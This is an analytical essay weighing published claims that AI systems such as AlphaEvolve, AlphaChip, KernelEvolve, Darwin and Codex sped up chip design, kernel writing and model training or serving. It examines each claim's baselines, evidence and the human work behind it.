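In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues made a similar claim about *cache replacement* in a report on AlphaEvolve's first year. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again soon. When it is full, a replacement policy determines which data to remove. They say AlphaEvolve achieved in two days what had previously taken a concerted human effort "spanning months".

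The claim almost certainly refers to *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which uses nearly the same words and whose two first authors appear in the report's acknowledgments. The paper describes a system, also called ArchAgent, that is built on AlphaEvolve and designs parts of processors. In the two-day search, the system wrote a policy for a simulated four-core processor, using recorded activity from 11 of Google's workloads. Compared with a standard policy that discards whatever has gone unused the longest, the new policy raised the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 8.2%, while SHiP, the best existing policy, raised it by 2.9%. The difference gives the 5.3% in the paper's summary. When the processor no longer prefetched data it was likely to need next, the lead over SHiP fell to 3.1 percentage points.

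Gupta and colleagues write that designing such a policy by hand would take months, but they don't name a team that did it for these workloads, which they describe as a previously unexplored class. Mockingjay, the best published policy on an older set of tests, did 9.5% worse on Google's workloads than the standard policy. So AlphaEvolve spent its two days on a problem with plenty of room for improvement. It also built on human work, since the search started from Mockingjay's code, the prompts included earlier policies such as SHiP, and the winning policy was very similar to SHiP.

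The evidence is better for the older tests, which researchers have competed on for years. ArchAgent took 18 days to beat Mockingjay by 0.9% on them. Gupta and colleagues asked the designers of earlier policies how long development had taken, excluding time spent writing papers, and concluded that ArchAgent was 3 to 5 times as fast. This comparison relies on the designers' recollections, but it does concern policies that people actually designed. The speedup is also much smaller than going from months to two days. *ArchAgent v2* (2026), which describes a later version of the system, says both results were achieved "within a month of autonomous search".

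The search time leaves out a lot of human work here too. One early policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% because of a loophole in the simulator, which let data disappear when the processor should have written it to memory. People also had to check by hand that the final policies could be built in hardware, and test them with parts removed to find out why they worked. Gupta and colleagues expect this checking to remain a key bottleneck. They tested the policies only in simulation, so their result is evidence about how fast AI can do design work but hasn't yet produced a faster processor.

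### Does Gemini speed up its own training?

Novikov and colleagues state in the white paper's abstract that AlphaEvolve accelerated the training of the language model it runs on. VentureBeat reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had improved "the very systems that power itself". This is literally true of the Gemini family, because Gemini models proposed the code for the tiling rule and Google uses the rule to train Gemini models.

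However, no model sped up its own training, because a model has to finish training before it can propose anything. The benefit goes to its successors. People also chose the kernel, built the evaluator and decided to deploy the result. The strength of any feedback loop depends on how much better, if at all, the successor becomes at finding the next improvement.

Part of the loop clearly exists, since AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models. But the tiling rule does very little to make those models stronger. Cutting training time by 1% lets Google finish a model slightly sooner or train it slightly longer, and neither would make the model noticeably better at writing kernels. Anthropic's policy gives an example of algorithmic efficiency improving threefold in a year. At that pace, ordinary progress yields a 1% gain about every three days.

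Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and write that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take on the order of months. If each round took four months and saved another 1%, Google would be training about 3% faster after a year. They see more potential in engineers building evaluators for many more problems once they see that the effort pays off. They also see more potential in training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the models learn to produce such solutions directly. That would improve the models' abilities as well as their training speed, and the 1% figure would not include this improvement.

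Google hasn't updated the figure for Gemini's training time since. Neither the May 2026 report nor the July post by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius gives a newer one, although the post lists gains in chip design, databases and compilers. The most striking training result in the post comes from a customer, the payments company Klarna, which reports that AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. AlphaEvolve could rewrite much more of Klarna's code than just a tiling rule, and the pipeline had probably received less expert tuning than Gemini's.

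Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief and one of the kernel project's five reviewers, made a much broader claim in November 2026. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and AI now helps its researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs by itself.

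Most of what he describes is diffuse assistance, which could easily save more time than a faster kernel. But release dates are poor evidence of how much time it saved, because they also depend on how many chips and researchers Google has and when it chooses to launch. The tiling rule contributes far less, but Google can measure its effect by switching back to the old rule and timing the same training step again.

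## AI-designed parts of Google's TPU chips

Google can undo a change to a tiling rule but not to a finished chip, so engineers judge hardware changes mostly by comparing designs before manufacture. Google credits AI with two contributions to its TPUs. AlphaEvolve, the system that found the tiling rule, simplified one arithmetic circuit, a small change that has caused little argument. AlphaChip, an older system, arranges the components in whole sections of the chip. Google and its critics have argued for years about whether it does this better than other methods.

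### Unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit

Engineers describe a circuit in Verilog, a language for specifying what the circuit stores and computes at each tick of the chip's clock. *Synthesis* software then translates the description into logic gates. Google's engineers had already heavily optimized a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for this circuit, with the goal of reducing the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it computes.

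Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits. They haven't published the code or said which bits these were, but a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers shows how a design could have some. Each number is at most 255, so the product is at most 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If an engineer has allowed 18 bits for the result, the top two are always zero, and any wires and gates that handle them take up space unnecessarily.

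Removing the wrong bit could cause errors on only a few inputs, which random tests might miss, and nobody can patch a circuit after the chip is made. Novikov and colleagues write that every proposal must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly, but they don't name the methods. The TPU's designers also checked the edit. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues thank four people for verifying and validating the results and another for providing the infrastructure to evaluate circuits.

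Novikov and colleagues also report that synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same improvement. The edit therefore probably had almost no effect on the finished chip, which would have lost the extra bits anyway. They see the benefit in making the improvement earlier, in code that engineers can read, and suggest that this kind of help could shorten chip design, but they don't report any time saved.

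Google's descriptions of this work have become grander. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues said Google had integrated the edit into an upcoming TPU, and the white paper described the project as an "early exploration". Tamulevičius later credited AlphaEvolve with speeding up the design of next-generation TPUs by "discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits". In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs.

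Dean's words hardly fit an edit that removed bits ordinary software also removes. He may mean a newer circuit, since the same report describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design, or he may be describing the 2025 edit more generously. An AI system produced the edit and Google adopted it, but it does not count as an attributable win because these accounts include no published measurement of the area or power saved.

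### How AlphaChip places components

AlphaChip works on a later stage of design. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit. Each block contains large components called *macros*, most of which are memory, and many small logic gates called *standard cells*. The macros need to be close to the components they connect to, because long wires delay signals and use more power, but far enough apart to leave room for the wires.

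*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) describes how engineers spend months on a chip's layout using commercial software, which can take 72 hours to evaluate one layout. Trying every arrangement is impossible because there are more than 10^2,500 ways to put 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells.

AlphaChip is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and doesn't use a language model. It places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional method then roughly places clusters of standard cells, and the system scores the layout on estimated wire length, wire congestion and component density. This score is a proxy for the chip's real speed and power consumption, which would take too long to calculate on every attempt. The network receives no reward until it has placed the last macro. *How Can Reinforcement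 Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that this delay makes learning inefficient, and proposes learning from human experts' layouts instead.

Google first pre-trained the network for 48 hours on up to 20 other blocks, then trained it further on the block it had to place. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that the network took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

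The main evidence comes from five TPU blocks. On all five, the slowest signal was less late in AlphaChip's layout than in the human one. On the first block, it missed its deadline by 84 picoseconds instead of 136. AlphaChip's layouts also had shorter wires on three blocks and used less power on three, but the combined delay of all late signals was worse on three. RePlAce, an academic placement program, produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on three blocks, though its slowest signals were later on all five. These results support the claim that AlphaChip's layouts are comparable to human ones better than the claim that they are superior.

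### The criticism and Google's reply

Critics objected that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak baselines. One was *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s that repeatedly moves or swaps components. It keeps every change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that makes the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that Google used a poor version of this method and ran RePlAce on clustered components, a use its developers never intended. He adds that Google didn't report the human designers' qualifications or effort, and that the six-hour figure excludes pre-training.

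The *Nature* paper also omitted a step. Before AlphaChip started, Google took a rough placement of all the components from commercial software and used it to adjust the clusters of standard cells. Critics suspected that this step gave AlphaChip an advantage.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt parts missing from Google's published code and tested the code on public chip designs. According to Markov, simulated annealing and commercial software beat Google's method, and the starting placement improved key results by 7% to 10%.

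Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not run AlphaChip properly: they had skipped pre-training, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped training too soon. In Google's experiments on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. Cheng and colleagues had also run their tests with older manufacturing technologies (45 and 12 nanometers), while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometers.

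Goldie and colleagues then ran AlphaChip without the starting placement. On one TPU block, the wire length was 5,133 without it and 5,176 with it, so AlphaChip did not seem to need it.

Google's best evidence comparing AlphaChip with commercial tools is a blind study from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. The study also included human experts, and AlphaChip produced the best layout most often. Blind ranking is a good safeguard against bias, but Google hasn't published the layouts or the size of the differences. Goldie and colleagues say the tools' standard license agreements forbid public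 comparisons.

Most people in the dispute have a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own system, and Kahng helped develop RePlAce. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software. They also say he had co-written an internal Google critique that he cited as a separate evaluation. A Google committee had blocked publication of that critique, finding that the experiments didn't support its conclusions.

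### *Nature*'s review and a second round of tests

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and began a second peer review. Markov had also cited fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues cite a court declaration saying that the employee told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence. *Nature* removed the warning in September 2024 and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues say an editor had told the authors that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov thinks the addendum leaves the main problems unsolved, because its new results cover only one more private TPU block.

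Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, a post that accompanied the addendum, named the system AlphaChip and announced the release of a pre-trained version. The release let Cheng and colleagues answer the objection about pre-training in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

This time they started from Google's pre-trained network, used 256 processes to collect experience and trained for twice as long as recommended. They kept to 8 GPUs, a setup Google's researchers had recommended. They also added 7-nanometer designs, including Google's public version of Ariane, which has 133 macros. Their runs on Ariane reached a better proxy score than Google had published, so they don't seem to have handicapped AlphaChip.

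Since the addendum mentions production blocks with more than 500 macros, they also built a design from four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros:

| Method | Wire length, 133 macros | Wire length, 532 macros | Running time, 532 macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.94 m | 3.89 m | 189 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 3.42 m | 10 hours |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 0.75 m | 3.05 m | 5 minutes |
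| Human experts | 0.93 m | 3.83 m | not reported |

On the larger design, AlphaChip's wires were 14% longer than simulated annealing's and 28% longer than the commercial tool's. AlphaChip ran on 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads, while simulated annealing used 80 threads and no GPUs. The wire lengths are estimates, because Google's public file lacks the information needed to finish the chip design and measure its timing. The larger design is also four copies of one processor, which may be quite unlike a real TPU block.

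Cheng and colleagues completed the design process for three other processors, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing gave shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip's layouts had less total delay in six. On the two larger processors, human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of six cases. On the smallest, AlphaChip's wires were shorter than the human experts' in two of three cases.

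The timing results are weaker evidence than the wire lengths. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Chance variation this large makes it hard to conclude much from timing on the five blocks in the *Nature* paper. AlphaChip's proxy score also had a correlation of only 0.09 with total delay, compared with 0.40 with wire length, where 1 means that two measures rank layouts identically and 0 means no relation. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in the first study that language models also train on a noisy proxy, predicting the next word.

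In the new tests, removing the starting placement did not make AlphaChip's layouts clearly worse, which agrees with Google's experiment and weakens one of the main criticisms. Goldie and colleagues had complained that the commercial software in the first study came out years after AlphaChip and might have copied it, so Cheng and colleagues ran a 2019 version of Cadence's tool, which predates Google's first paper on the method. On a 7-nanometer Ariane design, that version's layout still had wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

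This result is hard to reconcile with the blind study, but both could be right. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it was trained on, and Cadence's tool may not have been one of the two commercial tools in Google's study. Outsiders can't check either explanation. A news story in *Communications of the ACM* reports that Google and DeepMind did not supply benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when asked. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results.

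### Fifty layouts in production

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, along with 7 in Google's Axion processors. Google DeepMind says the layouts have improved with each generation of TPU. Markov suspects that Google used AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. They say they spent a long time earning the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts.

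The team had good reason to reject any layout that made the chip worse, so its decision to use AlphaChip's layouts is fairly strong evidence that they are good enough to manufacture. It is much weaker evidence that no other method would have done as well, since Google hasn't published which alternatives the team considered for each block. If simulated annealing or a commercial tool could have matched AlphaChip, its 50 layouts did not make Google's TPUs better than they would otherwise have been. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected AlphaChip to save thousands of hours of human effort per generation, but a commercial tool that finishes in minutes might save much of that time too.

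Google could narrow the disagreement by releasing an old chip block, perhaps one from TPU v5e, whose AlphaChip layouts date from 2020. Cheng and colleagues have already published the scripts for running the other methods.

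## Meta's kernel-writing agent

Meta uses AI to write kernels in bulk, whereas Google has published its AI-made improvements one at a time, such as a formula, a tiling rule and a circuit. Meta's system, KernelEvolve, takes a description of an operation and searches for a fast program that carries it out on a given chip. Meta's paper *KernelEvolve* (2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised the following July, reports kernels that run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as equivalent code in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. How impressive these speedups are depends heavily on how well optimized the PyTorch code was.

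### Too many kernels for the specialists

Meta has more than 1,500 neural networks that pick and rank ads. They run on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on MTIA, a chip Meta designed. Each network consists of *operators*, such as multiplying matrices or sorting a list, and each operator needs a kernel for each kind of chip. Chip makers supply excellent kernels for common operators. But the networks also use over 200 operators that prepare raw data, for example by turning a user's age into an age bracket, and most of these are too specialized for a chip maker's library.

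The KernelEvolve team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one chip. At that pace, covering 200 operators on three kinds of chip would take 23 to 92 person-years. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make much of the work obsolete.

A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one data-preparation step, Meta may have to do the preparation on separate servers with ordinary processors and send the results over the network. For one model on MTIA, the network trips added 10 to 20 milliseconds to a response that had to arrive within 100 milliseconds.

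### From request to kernel

According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an April blog post with the same title as the paper, an engineer names the operator, the chip and a performance goal. The system then looks up relevant pages in a collection of more than 100 documents. Some set rules, including a ban on kernels that merely call an existing library. Others explain general optimization methods or describe particular chips. The documents matter most for MTIA, Meta's proprietary chip, because language models learned almost nothing about it in training. Without the documents, the models write GPU code, which fails on MTIA.

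A language model, such as Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own, writes a candidate kernel. It usually writes in Triton, a programming language that works on all three kinds of chip. The candidate comes with a plain PyTorch version of the same operation and a set of test inputs. A script that the language model did not write runs both versions on the target chip. The kernel scores zero if it crashes or if its output differs from PyTorch's by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, its score is PyTorch's running time divided by its own.

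Profiling tools show where the kernel loses time, and the system uses their readings to choose which documents to include in the next prompt. If the kernel spends most of its time waiting for data, for example, the system adds pages about the chip's memory. Like AlphaEvolve, KernelEvolve stores its attempts and builds on the promising ones, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. It stops when it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or no longer makes progress.

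In production, Meta uses a new kernel only for the input sizes where it beats the existing code. One kernel for NVIDIA's H100 chip ran at half the speed of the usual method on large inputs it wasn't designed for, so Meta keeps the older code available for those inputs. This avoids slowdowns but doesn't catch kernels that compute wrong results. Meta's tests on sample inputs are weaker evidence of correctness than Google had for AlphaEvolve's attention kernel, which experts confirmed was correct for every possible input.

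### Perfect pass rates

KernelEvolve wrote kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operators on each of three chips, NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and MTIA v3. All 480 kernels passed the correctness tests, and so did its kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford.

Meta's blog post adds that every KernelBench kernel was faster than PyTorch, whereas the paper claims only that they were correct. Basic operators leave little room for improvement. The paper plots the search for six of the 160 basic operators, and four ended up with kernels faster than PyTorch's, but the kernel for addition reached only 0.70 times PyTorch's speed.

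The perfect pass rates are for whole searches, in which most attempts may fail. *Experience Graphs* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments with KernelEvolve in which 55% of candidates had bugs when the search started from scratch. Those failures waste computing time but do no other harm as long as the tests catch them.

### One kernel, two baselines

The 17-fold gain is for a kernel used when training models on MTIA. It handles part of RMSNorm, an operation that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The 1.25-fold gain is for searching an index to retrieve items. In both cases, the KernelEvolve team describes the baseline only as PyTorch, which can run an operation in several ways. On an NVIDIA chip, PyTorch often calls kernels tuned by NVIDIA's experts, and its compiler can merge neighboring operations. On MTIA, it may find no suitable kernel and send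 the work to an ordinary processor. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 17-fold gain was over a working MTIA kernel or this fallback.

The team gives much more detail about a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence, in this case a user's past actions. They compared KernelEvolve's version with PyTorch's ordinary function and with a common workaround, in which engineers reshape the data so that a better-tuned function for two-dimensional convolutions can process it.

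| Chip | Speed compared with the ordinary function | Speed compared with the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 times | 1.35 times |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 times | 1.62 times |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 times | 1.25 times |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 times | 1.06 times |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 times | 4.71 times |

On the MI350, an engineer who knew the workaround could have gotten nearly all of the gain without KernelEvolve. The gain on the H100 is more convincing because NVIDIA's library is mature. On that chip, PyTorch's ordinary function runs five kernels, three of which only convert data between layouts, while KernelEvolve's version runs two and skips those conversions. The gains are largest on MTIA, which also has the least developed software.

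Some of the paper's headline figures also come from favorable inputs. Its overview lists a speedup of 9.8 times for a kernel that shortens users' histories to a maximum length. That figure is from a test in which every history was already short enough, so the kernel had nothing to cut. When it had to shorten histories with several features, it was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the PyTorch code, which handled one feature at a time. The end-to-end speedup in production was 2 times. For another kernel, the overview lists a speedup of 2.5 times, which matches the results for small batches of data. At the batch size Meta normally uses, that kernel was 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as PyTorch.

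A 17-fold speedup can save less computing than a 1.25-fold one. If a kernel takes up 0.5% of a model's running time, making it 17 times as fast saves just under 0.5%. If a kernel takes up 20%, making it 1.25 times as fast saves 4%. Engineers usually tune the most heavily used kernels first, so the largest savings often come from code that is hard to speed up further.

Weak code also makes it harder to credit the AI with the whole gain. Suppose a kernel takes 17 milliseconds, an engineer could get it down to 2 in an afternoon, and an AI system gets it down to 1. The engineer could have saved 15 of the 16 milliseconds that the AI saved. If experts have already spent months on a kernel and an AI system makes it 1.25 times faster, the system has found a speedup they missed. Such gains tend to be small. *ForgeKernel* (2026), which describes a newer kernel-writing system, reports an average gain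 of 10% over expert code.

However, the engineer may never have had time to improve the kernel. Meta needs thousands of kernels, and some of its weak code might have stayed in use until the company retired the model that used it. In that case, the full 17-fold gain is due to KernelEvolve, even though the kernel is little evidence of whether AI can outdo an expert.

### Kernels with nothing to replace

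MapId, one of Meta's data-preparation steps, replaces scattered ID numbers with consecutive ones. The older MTIA v2i chip has no kernels for five of the operators MapId uses, so PyTorch sends that work to a CPU. KernelEvolve's version runs entirely on the chip and was up to 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch's. On MTIA v3, which supports more of the operators, it was at most 1.36 times as fast, and it was slower than PyTorch with the largest batch. The speedup was larger on the older chip mostly because that chip lacked kernels.

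If a model couldn't run on a chip before the new kernel, there is no earlier running time from which to calculate a speedup. The kernel's value depends on what Meta would have done without it, which might have been to wait for an expert, pay for extra servers or keep the model on NVIDIA's chips. If 1,000 new chips would have sat idle for four weeks without the kernel, writing it immediately gains 672,000 chip-hours, even if the kernel is mediocre.

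### Adding up many small gains

Results for whole models are easier to interpret than results for single kernels, because they already account for each kernel's share of the running time. According to Meta's blog post, KernelEvolve increased the inference throughput of an ads model called Andromeda on NVIDIA chips by more than 60%, over a baseline that already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries. With a 60% gain, Meta can serve the same traffic with 37.5% fewer chips. KernelEvolve also sped up training of an ads model on MTIA by more than 25%. A 25% gain cuts the chip time needed by 20%.

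These savings can be attributed to KernelEvolve and are much larger in percentage terms than the 1% from AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, but they are in advertising models. Meta has not published how many chips these models use or whether the freed capacity goes to AI research. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes a larger system that includes KernelEvolve and that proposes and runs experiments on ads models, which is closer to AI research than writing kernels is.

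KernelEvolve's database records each attempt's score and the attempt it built on, so Meta can trace where its kernels came from in great detail. Dividing the credit is harder, because the system can start a new search from the best kernels of earlier ones and looks up code that Meta's engineers have written. Liao, He and colleagues tested how much earlier searches help. In averages over three runs per setting, KernelEvolve took 51 attempts to find a kernel 1.2 times as fast as the baseline when it started from nothing, and about five when it had access to earlier results. So a kernel that seems to have taken five attempts may depend heavily on earlier searches.

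However, the searches that relied most on reuse tried 8 combinations of strategies instead of 20, and their best kernel was 1.36 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.49 times for searches that started from nothing. Meta also uses records of past searches to train smaller models to write kernels, so successful kernels can improve the system that writes later ones.

Finding the kernels' total effect requires measurements across all of Meta's servers. Adding up the speedups in the database would not work, because two kernels may belong to the same model, Meta may replace that model a month later, and a new chip may make both kernels obsolete. Meta has unusually good tools for measuring across its servers. *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (Meta, 2026) describes monitoring software that can detect a slowdown as small as 0.005%.

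The total in that post is for Meta's whole efficiency program, not for AI alone. The post opens by crediting AI agents with "recovering hundreds of megawatts" of power, but later attributes those savings to the program, to which the AI systems "contribute". Engineers had worked on efficiency for years before Meta had the agents, and Meta doesn't separate the engineers' savings from the AI's.

In December 2026, Meta described another agent, ASEA, which tunes the servers that run its ads models. According to Meta, in its first four months ASEA contributed to about two-thirds of the savings needed to meet an efficiency target. Rupture Brief Tech's *Meta Says Its ASEA Agent Contributed to About Two-Thirds of an Ads...* (2026) points out that Meta did not disclose the target's size or how it divided credit between the agent and the engineers who approved the changes. Meta also says two changes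 halved the capacity that one new model needed, but the comparison is with an untuned version of the same model, which engineers would presumably have tuned anyway.

### Microsoft's Darwin and Autoperf

Microsoft has published more about how much its engineers produce with such a service. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) describes Darwin, which has tens to hundreds of coding agents work on one measurable goal, such as answering database queries faster. Each agent writes a change, tests it, fixes its own bugs and suggests what to try next. Another system, Hotspan, proposes what to optimize based on measurements from running services. In Google's AlphaEvolve projects, people chose what to optimize.

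Darwin's speedups vary as widely with the baseline as Meta's do. It made an experimental data-storage program 1,600 times as fast in a project that took an engineer three hours. Its best version of a GPU kernel was 2.6 times as fast as the original. This smaller speedup is much stronger evidence of skill because Microsoft already used the original kernel in a product.

A Microsoft performance team uses these tools, under the name Autoperf, on tens of code repositories for the company's business software. The team produced 0.35 pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer-hour. Pavlenko and colleagues estimate that this is 4.7 times the rate of manual work and 3 times the rate with the best coding agents. That rate excludes the 57% of its time that the team spent building the system and connecting it to new repositories. Over all its hours, the team produced 0.15 pull requests per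 hour, about twice the manual rate. The long-run advantage over manual work may fall between these two multiples, since some of the setup work won't need repeating.

The median improvement was a factor of 1.72, but this figure combines gains in speed with savings in memory and processor use. Like a kernel's speedup, it doesn't measure how much of Microsoft's total computing each change affects.

Pavlenko and colleagues also estimate that users of open-source software could save $230 million to $616 million a year. The researchers ran Darwin on 45 widely used open-source projects, with a language-model budget of $2,500 per project. Darwin improved all of them, and the 20 largest improvements averaged 13.8%. The researchers then estimated how many computers run those 20 projects and assumed that 10% of the installations would adopt the changes.

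If every project gained the average of 13.8%, each installation would need about 12% less computing. The estimate then implies that the world spends roughly $19 billion to $51 billion a year running these 20 projects. It also assumes that gains on test workloads carry over to real ones and that users switch off the computers they no longer need. Picking the 20 best results after the fact probably makes the average somewhat higher than it would be on a second test.

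Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate could be 10 to 100 times too high. Even then, the savings would be at least $2.3 million a year, compared with about $100,000 for the language models. But the $100,000 leaves out the time project maintainers would need to review the changes, and the comparison assumes that the maintainers accept them.

Review is a growing problem inside Microsoft as well. Pavlenko and colleagues write that making coding ten times as fast speeds up software production as a whole only modestly, because people still have to choose what to build, check the result and keep it running. A 23% faster kernel likewise produced only a 1% saving for Gemini, because in both cases only part of the work got faster. According to Rupture Brief Tech, Meta now calls validation the bottleneck for ASEA, whose changes all need an engineer's approval.

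## OpenAI's models tuning the systems that serve them

OpenAI has used its language models to make serving language models cheaper, whereas most of the savings that Meta and Microsoft report are in advertising models, databases and business software. OpenAI reports that token generation became over 20% faster in April 2026 and that serving costs fell by 20% in July. These figures are much larger than the 1% that Google saved in training Gemini, but OpenAI has published less than Google did about what it changed and how it measured the effect.

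### How serving works

A language model reads and writes words or pieces of words called *tokens*. To choose the next token, it runs the text through every layer of its network, which gives a probability for each possible token. This calculation is called a *forward pass*. Each new token normally takes another pass, so a 100-token answer takes about 100, as Ojstersek explains in *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*.

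A chip that handled one request at a time would spend most of each pass reading the model's parameters from memory. Companies therefore *batch* requests, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for dozens of answers. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy runs on a group of chips that exchange partial results.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes dividing the work at three levels. OpenAI first routes each request by location, available capacity and chip type. Within a cluster, it then picks a copy of the model based on how busy each copy is, how long the text is, and whether the copy has saved work from earlier in the conversation. Finally, it splits each copy's work among chips, parts of the network, and the computing cores inside each chip.

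An uneven split at any level leaves chips idle, because a group can't move on until its slowest member has finished. If seven chips finish a step in 8 milliseconds and the eighth takes 10, the seven wait 2 milliseconds. A good split is hard to find because requests differ. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing a long answer mostly involves fetching data from memory, and the mix of the two changes constantly.

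### Splitting requests by size

The first disclosure, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), describes how OpenAI splits work among a chip's cores. OpenAI used to cut requests into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could share a chip. No fixed number suits all traffic, because with too few chunks a long request keeps one core busy while the others sit idle, and with too many the chip wastes time starting chunks and combining their results.

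As an invented example, suppose a chip with eight cores receives one request that takes 8 milliseconds of work and seven that take 1 millisecond each. The software can split a request into chunks that run on different cores, but each chunk adds 0.1 milliseconds of overhead. If it splits every request into eight chunks, each core gets one chunk of each request and finishes after 2.675 milliseconds, of which 0.8 is overhead. If it splits only the long request, there are 15 chunks with 1 millisecond of work each. No core gets more than two, so the chip finishes after 2.2 milliseconds, which is 22% faster. The best way to split the work depends on the mix of requests.

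Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analyzed weeks of production traffic and wrote heuristics for partitioning and balancing the work. OpenAI reports that they raised token generation speeds by over 20%. The baseline was a fixed number of chunks, which is the kind of simple rule engineers write when they don't have time for a better one. Google's scheduling rule gained only 0.7%, but over a function that engineers had been refining for about a decade.

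OpenAI doesn't report whether it measured the 20% on test requests or live traffic. The figure could mean that each user receives tokens faster or that each chip produces more of them. If each chip produces 20% more tokens, OpenAI needs 17% fewer chips for the same amount of text, but the saving could be smaller if only the users' speed rose.

Codex also sketched approaches, set up experiments and helped engineers decide which optimizations deserved more work. This help was spread across many tasks, and OpenAI gives no figure for its effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 generates each token as quickly as the less capable GPT-5.4, but that can't be credited to Codex alone, because OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with the Nvidia systems that run it.

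### Kernels and a draft model

In July, OpenAI described a broader effort with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its next family. Engineers used Sol in Codex to search production traffic for overlooked imbalances, test routing strategies and keep adjusting the routing rules. OpenAI says better load balancing "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving but gives no number. Some of this work may extend the April heuristics, since both deal with the split inside a copy of the model.

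Sol also worked on the forward pass. It found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and it rewrote the production kernels. OpenAI says these changes, along with Sol's other kernel improvements, cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%. If cost is proportional to chip time, the same chips can now produce 25% more text.

Like Meta's whole-model results, this end-to-end figure already accounts for each kernel's share of the work. But OpenAI doesn't say which models or months the 20% covers, or how it separated the effect of Sol's changes from that of other changes made in the same period. The baseline is presumably the earlier production software. With a billion users, OpenAI had good reason to tune that software well, but it doesn't say how much it had tuned the old kernels.

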